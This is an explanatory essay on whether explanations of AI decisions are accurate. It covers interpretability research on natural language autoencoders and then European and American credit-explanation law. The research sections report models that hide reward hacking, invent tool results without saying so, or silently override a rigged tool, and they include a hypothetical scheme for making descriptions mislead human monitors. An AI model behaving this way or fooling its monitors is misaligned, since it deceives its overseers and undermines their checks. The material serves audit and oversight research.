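In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that there is a more fundamental problem than invented details. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it but doesn't explain what it does.

Their example is a description with two parts. One lists apologetic words, such as "sorry", that tend to accompany the state, and the other claims that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score. If the claim does affect the score, that is because its wording moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original or further away, not because the claim is true or false.

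The same could happen with a lender's model that has learned System C's rule. The descriptions "the applicant's postcode, which counts against her" and "the applicant's postcode, which makes no difference" both identify an activation that represents the postcode. For an applicant from the refused postcode, only the first is true, but the two might score equally well.

Šekrst and Geld do not think the steering experiments answer this objection. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" did change what the model did, but they argue that this evidence came from steering the model and watching its output, as in the experiment that made Claude answer "Sacramento", and not from the rebuilding score. They also think the result leaves open whether the activation was a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

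Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that a score based only on rebuilding activations can't rule out descriptions that mislead people. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "approve" wherever it would have written "refuse", and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding each activation. The rebuilt activations and the score would stay the same, but people would take the descriptions to mean the opposite. The proof doesn't show that trained systems behave this way, and the penalty on unusual wording makes such a simple swap unlikely.

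### Evidence for the objection

A researcher who independently developed a similar method found that its descriptions were very good at identifying activations. Given a description of one of 1,000 activations, the reconstructor produced an output closest to the right one 95.7% of the time. But when the model was processing a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description preserved the general situation and got the people and objects wrong, with Sarah giving away marbles instead.

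Denamganaï measured the two abilities separately, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In one test, a judge used a description to pick out the conversation it came from. In the other, a judge used the description to tell a true statement about the conversation from eight false ones, each of which differed from the true statement in only one or two claims. The results are on a scale where 0% is what a judge achieves with a description of a different conversation, and 100% is perfect.

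For Qwen, the gain was 58% to 74% on the first test. On the second, a language model that judged the statements using the descriptions gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the conversation itself, it gained 92% to 100%. So the descriptions mostly conveyed what a conversation was about but lost the details that separate a true account from a similar false one.

Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers initially trained a natural language autoencoder for a Qwen model on deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained in the usual way, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the usual version.

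The false descriptions still tended to quote the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough to rebuild much of the activation. The main training did remove some useless text. When the researchers had Claude end every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But training creates no pressure to remove false text that does help. The model was small, and Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, so these percentages don't apply to every system. The results do show that text can score well even when it is almost entirely false.

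### Do the descriptions help predict behaviour?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the descriptions help explain a model's behaviour. The researchers first collected surprising behaviours and found by experiment which changes to the prompt affected them. For example, Gemma-3-27B usually said that a short piece of code produced random whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1.

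Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict whether such changes would alter a model's behaviour. It did no better with descriptions of the model's activations than with the conversation alone. Two other tools that read activations didn't help either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour.

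This fits the objection closely, although most of the behaviours were fairly simple. Karvonen and colleagues think that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to deceive a grader, may leave clearer traces in activations. They still conclude that people should treat causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence.

### How researchers use the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the text for themes rather than trusting any single sentence, giving more weight to claims that recur at several points, and confirming important findings by another method. In their data, claims that appeared repeatedly were more likely to be true.

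An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions generated from its activations referred to Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

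In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions generated from its activations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and tracing the model's features supported this.

Šekrst and Geld accept this approach but point out that it depends on having another method. Often there is none for the things people most want to detect, such as hidden goals. For instance, Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs that it suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower such rates. These results are good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use. But the same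 pattern would appear if the activations registered only the artificial style of the prompts and Claude had no belief about being tested.

They suggest using the steering procedure as a routine check. A researcher would edit only the part of a description that says what the activation does, and see whether the activation rebuilt from the description changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies.

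### Audits with known answers

Researchers can also test how far to trust the descriptions by using them on questions whose answers are already known. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An AI auditor that could read descriptions of the model's activations identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time, so the descriptions contained useful information. However, the motive appeared only in descriptions of activations from around the middle of the network, not in those from a later layer, so an auditor can't assume that nothing is wrong because a description doesn't mention a problem.

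Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built several such audits for a small model, Qwen3-8B, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one, the model had to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations held information that the model could not report when asked directly.

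In a second audit, Qwen had to complete clerical tasks with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". A judge reading the descriptions wrongly reported an invention in about 1% of the cases where Qwen had invented nothing.

In a third audit, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's results suggest a different explanation, at least for the two models in that study. A simple probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions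 never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that as training continued, the rebuilding score kept rising while the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen solved mathematics problems. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate. Rewarding them throughout training also reduced false claims, but mainly by making the text vague. One description that had wrongly named particular universities became "academic event or presentation announcement".

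These audits measure how reliable a method is on average, so they don't establish whether a particular description is correct. Suppose an auditor reads in a generated description that a lender's model treated an applicant's postcode as a reason to refuse her. The description is a good reason to investigate, but being generated from the model's activations doesn't make it correct. Resubmitting the application with a different postcode would show whether the postcode affected the decision, and steering the model could show whether that activation was responsible. Either test could prove the description wrong, whereas the rebuilding score could stay high even if the model had ignored the postcode.

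## What the law requires an explanation to get right

A refused loan applicant can't read the activations inside a lender's model, and she usually can't resubmit her application with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes, so what she learns depends largely on what the law requires the lender to tell her. Laws in Europe and the United States differ in which decisions they cover, how much a lender must disclose, and which parts of an explanation have to be true.

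### A phone contract for €10 a month

The main European rule is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that it does.

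The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically, and the operator concluded that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK went back to court.

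The second court noticed a more serious problem. The information sent to CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the operator had relied on a profile that made it doubt she could pay €10 a month. The court thought there were clear signs that the agency's information was "contrary to the facts".

The court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data the agency had used, its formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled CK to all of this.

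The Court of Justice answered that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It relied partly on the GDPR's translations. The Dutch text refers to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the Czech and Polish versions use words for "logic" that can mean procedure and principles. The Court also relied on the rule's purpose. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons.

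Sending CK the formula would not have been enough, because according to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. But a system's complexity doesn't excuse an agency from explaining it. The agency has to let the person understand which of her data it used. It also has to let her understand how it used them, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

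The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. "One fewer missed payment would have changed the result" is a statement of this kind.

### What "actually applied" means

In CK's case, the Court didn't have to choose between the mechanism and the pattern of behaviour, because the agency's information pointed to the wrong result and so would be incorrect on either view. A mechanist might still cite the judgment as support, since it requires the explanation to describe what the agency actually did and refers to "the functioning of the mechanism". But the Court also suggested using counterfactuals about the inputs, which supports the opposing view because such counterfactuals can't distinguish System A's formula from System B's table.

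The judgment creates a risk for a lender that makes false claims about its procedure. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" was a claim about how it had combined CK's data. The Court said that if the actual profile differed from the result the agency had reported, the agency had to explain the difference and describe how it had produced the actual profile. A lender that runs System B and tells applicants that it weighed each missed payment at 5 is making a similar claim falsely. The lender could avoid this risk by telling applicants only what change would have altered the result.

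A true counterfactual may still leave out too much. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income, but not that it deducted points for her postcode. The Court requires an explanation to show which personal data the company used, so this statement would probably fail on its own. But the Court left national courts to decide when a counterfactual is sufficient.

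### Checking the explanation against the system

The Austrian court had worried that the right would be worthless if companies could give false information that no one could check. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, but said that the general right of access lets CK verify the personal data behind the decision and obtain the credit profile. With the profile, she could at least see that the agency had told her something different from what it told the phone operator.

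Companies often reply that the rest is a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that believes this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list. The Court held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret.

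An official may therefore see details of a system that the applicant never does. The judgment provides for this so that the official can decide what to disclose, and doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether the explanation is true. Authorities can test this, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their work. Article 5 also makes companies responsible for demonstrating that they handle personal data transparently, which might be difficult for a lender that has never checked its explanations against its system.

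### When a score is already a decision

Credit agencies have also argued that they don't make decisions. In *Case C-634/21* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023), a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

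Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether she gets credit. In the German case, the bank refused a loan almost every time the score was too low.

Without this ruling, the woman might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA could have said the decision was the bank's, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Because the score counts as a decision, SCHUFA owes her meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

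The ruling also affects which system an explanation must describe. Someone who learns only that the bank refuses everyone below a certain score has a true explanation of the bank's last step, but not of the score that determined the outcome. If the bank draws on the score only weakly, or a loan officer makes a real judgment of her own, the score may not count as a decision under Article 22.

### Two newer European rights

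Two later laws cover some decisions that a person helps make. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, except systems used to detect fraud. Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies to lenders that use automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay a loan.

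| Rule | When it applies | What the explanation must cover | Standard in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | "Meaningful"; the Court added "actually applied" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision is based on a high-risk system's output, has such effects, and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the decision-making procedure, and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |
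| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | "Clear and comprehensible" |

None of these articles explicitly requires the explanation to be accurate, but the requirement is easy to infer, since an explanation that misstates a system's role in a decision has not explained that role. The Court of Justice inferred a similar requirement from the word "meaningful", and it could reasonably read the newer laws the same way.

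Article 86 covers the decision as well as the AI system, so a lender whose network only estimates the risk of default would also have to explain the cut-off that led to a refusal. The organisation that uses the system has this duty, even if another company built it. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR will often apply instead when no human is involved in the decision.

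Under Article 18, a consumer can also give the lender her own view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. She doesn't have to show that the decision was fully automated. The directive, which doesn't cover mortgages, required EU countries to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

The status of Article 86 is less settled. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, like most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Steptoe's *The European Commission Published Its Proposed Reform of the EU Data Protection*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI half of the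 package on 7 May 2026. Postponing the main high-risk obligations does not automatically postpone the right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act. An applicant who wants to rely on that right would need to check the final amendments.

The other half of the package would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's version of Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then began negotiating over the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. By June, according to Truth on the Market, the two halves of the package had "diverged sharply". Unless the EU adopts a different text, Article 22 still applies as the Court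 interpreted it. In any case, the duty to explain the logic comes from Article 15, while Article 22 mainly determines when companies may automate a decision.

### American lenders must give their real reasons

People in the United States have no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they have long had one for credit refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse an application, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B sets out the details, and the federal agency responsible for it, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes an official commentary.

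The CFPB's commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, is more explicit about accuracy than any of the European texts. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender can't omit a factor that was a principal reason, and it must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

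However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

The lender could therefore write only "missed payments" in our applicant's notice. This would be true whether the lender used System A or System B, because both consider her missed payments. The notice "your income is below our minimum" would name a factor that both systems consider, but describe it inaccurately.

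An explanation must also get some facts about procedure right. If a system automatically refuses people because of one factor, the lender must disclose that factor. System C's lender would have to tell an applicant from the refused postcode that her postcode was the reason, even if she had also missed payments. It would not have to mention the postcode check to our applicant, who lives elsewhere, because her postcode was not a reason for her refusal.

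Similarly, a lender might calculate a score and then have a loan officer review the applications that pass. The reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed, even if factors from a stage the applicant passed are also plausible. So if the officer refuses someone, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score took the same factors into account.

### Two lawful answers to one question

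Regulation B does not prescribe a method for deciding which factors were the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

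These methods can disagree. System A's formula gives our applicant 40 points for income and −15 for her missed payments. Suppose people who only just passed had an average income of 38 and 1.5 missed payments, while the averages for all applicants were 60 and 2.

| Comparison group | Group's points for income | Her shortfall | Group's points for missed payments | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
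| People who only just passed | 38 | None | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| All applicants | 60 | 20 | −10 | 5 |

Under the first comparison, missed payments are her only reason for refusal. Under the second, income ranks first, although she earns more than the typical person who only just passed. SHAP values also depend on the choice of comparison. With only two factors, a lender could list both. But with fifty factors, the two comparisons might produce quite different lists of four, and either would be acceptable under the commentary.

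The law therefore requires the factors on the list to be real, but lets the lender choose between two meanings of "principal". Each meaning produces a list that is correct for a particular comparison between the applicant and other people. Since the notice need not name the comparison, she may not know which one the lender used.

System B assigns no points, so its lender would have to find the principal reasons another way, for example by changing one input at a time and looking up the new result. The commentary does not require the lender to describe the table.

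### Guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to AI, stating that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so means they can't give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

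Under a second circular, lenders using AI often can't rely on the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). In one of the circular's examples, a lender's algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. The lender would probably break the law by telling her that her income was insufficient, even if it thought her profession was related to her future income.

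The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Its notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (July 2026) says the agency's position is that machine-learning models do not relieve lenders of their disclosure duties.

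The circulars interpreted duties already in the Act, the regulation and the commentary, so withdrawing them did not remove those duties. A lender must still give accurate reasons when its model is opaque, but it no longer has the agency's express warning that an unvalidated approximation may not be good enough.

The CFPB has also amended Regulation B itself. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three main changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns the reasons for a refusal. One removes provisions that supported disparate-impact claims, which allege that a practice is unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued over the changes on 29 October,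 according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

The amendments could make a truthful explanation less useful. Suppose a lender correctly tells an applicant that she was refused because of her postcode, and most people in that postcode belong to one ethnic group. She would know why she was refused, but the amendments would weaken her grounds under Regulation B for challenging the refusal.

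### The United Kingdom and Colorado

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22, on automated decisions, with new Articles 22A to 22D. Companies now have more freedom than in the EU to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Companies must give people information about such decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

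The new articles don't specify how detailed or accurate that information must be. People in the UK still have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when they interpret this right, but the judgment doesn't bind them.

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

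A duty to show someone all the data is broader than a duty to name the principal reasons. If System C's lender operated in Colorado, our applicant should learn that the lender had used her postcode, which a federal notice could leave out. She would not learn from the data alone that her postcode had made no difference to the refusal, or that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment.

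## How accurate a legally required explanation should be

The credit laws of Europe and the United States don't specify how accurate an explanation must be overall or how to measure its accuracy. The right standard depends on what people need the explanation for. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, lists three uses: detecting mistakes, identifying unfair practices and seeking redress. A refused applicant may also want to know how to get the loan next time.

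### What each purpose requires

Suppose the lender's file shows 3 missed payments, but the applicant missed only 2. With the right number, she would have scored 30 and got the loan. To find the error, she needs to know that the lender considered her missed payments and recorded 3 of them. She doesn't need to know how much weight they carried. But the explanation has to list every factor that could have affected the result, because she won't know to check any that are left out.

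If her file is accurate and she wants a different outcome, she needs a counterfactual that is true of the system that will assess her next application. One that is true only of a simpler model imitating that system could mislead her.

To contest the decision, she needs to know the rule that decided her case, so that she can argue that the lender misapplied it. She also needs to know the lender's reason for the rule, so that she can argue that the rule is bad.

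Even a fully accurate explanation of a single decision cannot reliably expose discrimination, because detecting it requires comparing decisions about different people. An auditor needs to know how the system treats similar applicants from different groups, including groups with no applicants yet.

System C refuses everyone from one postcode. If its lender explains decisions with System A's formula and leaves out the postcode check, the explanation can fail to serve any of the four purposes.

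| Purpose | What must be accurate | Whom the omission can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | The factors used and the values on file | Anyone whose file shows the refused postcode by mistake |
| Changing the outcome | The result of the suggested change on the lender's own system | Anyone who lives in the refused postcode or moves there |
| Contesting the decision | The rule that decided the case, and the reason for it | Anyone who lives in the refused postcode |
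| Exposing discrimination | The treatment of similar people in different groups | Any auditor who relies on the explanation |

Our applicant lives elsewhere, so she could correct her missed payments, improve her chances and contest her refusal without knowing about the check. A lender could therefore give nearly all its customers the explanation they need and still hide the check from an auditor.

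Legal requirements for explanations also differ between areas of law. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared company law, data protection law, and product safety and liability law on 17 properties of explanations, such as whether an explanation is correct, how long it is and whether people can object to it. Each area required a different combination, and existing methods did not fully satisfy any area's requirements. They fell short mainly in correctness and in showing how confident people can be in an explanation. Companies can compare several methods to look for errors, but Fresz and colleagues note that there is no established way to proceed when the methods disagree.

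### Why a true explanation may not overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods help very little when someone contests a loan refusal because they think the lender made a mistake. This differs from asking how to get a loan next time, when the applicant accepts that the refusal was right.

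They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is epistemically incorrect if her true probability of repaying, given the facts the lender considers, is above the lender's cut-off. A lender can avoid the second error and still make the first, because some applicants below the cut-off would still repay.

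Suppose the applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to her. If the two should get the same decision, the lender's system is wrong about one of them. But the error may be approving the other person, in which case the lender should have refused both.

Feature attributions have a similar weakness. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval, which seems absurd. Even if her intuition is correct, this shows only that the model's estimates are wrong for some applications similar to hers. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that for counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, a conflict with a correct intuition reveals an error on some similar input. This is weak evidence because most models make some errors.

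They think other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision, such as proof that the data was incorrect. If the applicant proves that she missed only 2 payments, and the lender's own system approves her with that number, the lender can defend its refusal only by questioning its own system. She would need to see the data on file and test corrected values.

Equally good models can also disagree. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a network starts with, so a lender could train 100 models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose 70 of them would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is right given her data, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

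The applicant might also have evidence that the system never considers, such as proof that she missed the payments during an illness that is now over. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a lender's estimates are as good as its information allows, taking more information into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all this evidence. They acknowledge that providing it would be expensive, since lenders would have to train extra models and answer people who send in new information. But they reply that a lender that can't support challenges to its decisions perhaps shouldn't automate them.

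Their argument deliberately leaves ethical objections aside. An applicant who learns that System C refused her because of her postcode has grounds to argue that the rule is unfair or unlawful, without having to prove that she would have repaid. Explanations are therefore more useful for challenging the rule a lender used than for showing that the lender misjudged an applicant.

Even a perfect description of how a model works would also fail to reveal some mistakes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that an error can originate outside the model's internal logic, as when a file contains someone else's debts. Evidence is useful only if somebody has to consider it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people also need a forum to hear their challenge, clear standards and effective remedies.

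### Can a lender choose a method that complies?

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten explanation methods to help companies choose among them. A lawyer on the team worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. The researchers then rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property, based on published research. They used ChatGPT to generate initial ratings and changed all of them.

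For Article 86, the right to an explanation, methods were scored on faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP got 5 out of 5 on both aspects of faithfulness (leaving out irrelevant inputs and including relevant ones), 4 out of 5 on both aspects of robustness, and 3 out of 5 on brevity. These scores convert to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and their average, 0.8, was the highest of any method.

Anchors came next with an average score of 0.68. The researchers gave the method only 1 out of 5 for stability, which they consider mandatory under Article 86, but a perfect score for brevity raised the average. A short explanation doesn't help an applicant if it may change each time the lender generates it.

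SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is also a doubtful guide to the law. Fresz and colleagues say SHAP's explanations aren't necessarily correct, and SHAP values can change with the choice of comparison group. Sovrano and colleagues found that their rankings held when they varied the weights of the legal requirements, but they didn't vary the ratings of the methods, which matter at least as much. They don't claim the scores prove compliance, and they plan to test them in real cases.

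A method may be the wrong thing to certify. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) gathered legal scholars' views on technical explanations and could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars' opinions depended heavily on whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights, and the same SHAP values might do that for one applicant but not for another.

### Requiring a description of the mechanism

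A law could require lenders to describe how their systems work inside. This would help auditors most, because an auditor who reads System C's code will find the postcode check without having to guess which postcode to test.

Nobody can yet guarantee such a description for a neural network that had learned the same rule, since tracing often fails and different proposed circuits can pass the same tests. A lender with this duty might submit a description that no one could verify, and most applicants would have little use for it.

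The duty makes more sense if the lender owes it to a supervisor and it covers the parts that people wrote. Cut-offs, hand-written checks and the list of inputs are often outside the network, and a lender can describe them exactly. In System C, such a description would reveal the postcode check.

### Requiring readable models

Rudin proposes using only readable models for high-stakes decisions. This would remove much of the need to verify explanations, because the model itself is the explanation.

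The main objection is that some people might lose access to credit. Bauer, Franke and colleagues' *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (2026), a policy paper from a German financial research institute, raises this concern about borrowers with little credit history. Complex models may be able to identify good borrowers among them from other data, such as everyday transactions. If lenders simplify their models to avoid legal trouble, they may misjudge these people's risk or turn them away.

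Bauer and colleagues don't estimate how many borrowers this would affect, while Rudin has evidence that readable models often predict just as well on data like income and past payments. The law could therefore require a lender that wants to use an opaque model to show first that the model makes better decisions than the best readable one available.

Anyone could read System C's postcode check, but that wouldn't make it fair. Górski (2026) adds in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that even simple models take some expertise to follow, so applicants would still need someone to explain what the formula means for them.

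### Explanation cards

Another option is to let lenders keep their models but require them to state exactly how far each explanation can be trusted. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a card with this information to each explanation. Members of the same team had already proved that many common explanations are uninformative about complicated systems.

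In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to increase this to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that having more than $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning a little more. Both assumptions can be false for a complicated model, even though the counterfactual is true.

To write a card, the bank examines its system around the suggested change and finds a region in which the advice holds. Günther and colleagues made a card for a decision tree trained on German loan data. According to the card, an applicant should increase her savings to 100 Deutschmarks, and any larger amount will also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change of job might. The team proves that adding such a region makes a counterfactual informative.

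System A's lender could write, "You will get the loan if you have 2 missed payments or fewer and an income of 40 or more." This would be false for System C, so the lender would have to add an exception for the refused postcode. The card would then reveal the postcode check to every applicant.

But System C's lender could instead write that the advice holds "as long as you stay at your current address". This would be true for our applicant, and it would protect her from moving to the wrong place without revealing that such a place exists. So cards work well for helping people change an outcome, but auditors can't rely on them to expose discrimination.

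Günther and colleagues think the cards could also help companies comply with Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Under a 2026 amendment, this duty applies to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings, and in their proposal the company that provides the explanation also writes the card.

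### Testing explanations for errors

A decision tree is simple enough for its owner to calculate in which cases a piece of advice holds. With a large network, someone usually has to test a sample of explanations to estimate how often they are wrong.

Suppose an auditor picks 200 of the lender's refused applicants at random. Each applicant's explanation implies what the system would do if some detail of the application changed. The auditor makes that change, resubmits the application and compares the result with the explanation. If the two disagree in 4 cases, the estimated error rate is 4 ÷ 200 = 2%.

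The true rate could be higher or lower, because another 200 applicants might have given a different result. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 5%. If the true rate were above 5%, the auditor would find 4 or fewer contradictions in less than one audit out of 40. Checking 2,000 applicants and finding the same proportion of contradictions would narrow the interval to roughly 1.4% to 2.7%.

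Whether a 2% error rate is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. At that rate, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year would mislead about 2,000 of them. If the explanation is a specific promise, such as "one fewer missed payment would have changed the result", the lender need not accept any errors, because it can check each promise beforehand by submitting the changed application to the system once. Error rates are more useful for general statements, such as "missed payments matter more than income for most applicants", and for letters written by a language model.

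An average also doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one group. If only 10 of the 200 applicants came from one postcode, and all 4 contradictions were among them, the explanations would have been wrong for 40% of the people tested there.

The sample may miss some groups entirely. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over 1,000 postcodes, and System C refuses everyone from one of them. A random sample of 200 applicants has only about an 18% chance of including anyone from that postcode. The auditor would be certain to find the postcode check by taking one application that the system approves and resubmitting it with each of the 1,000 postcodes.

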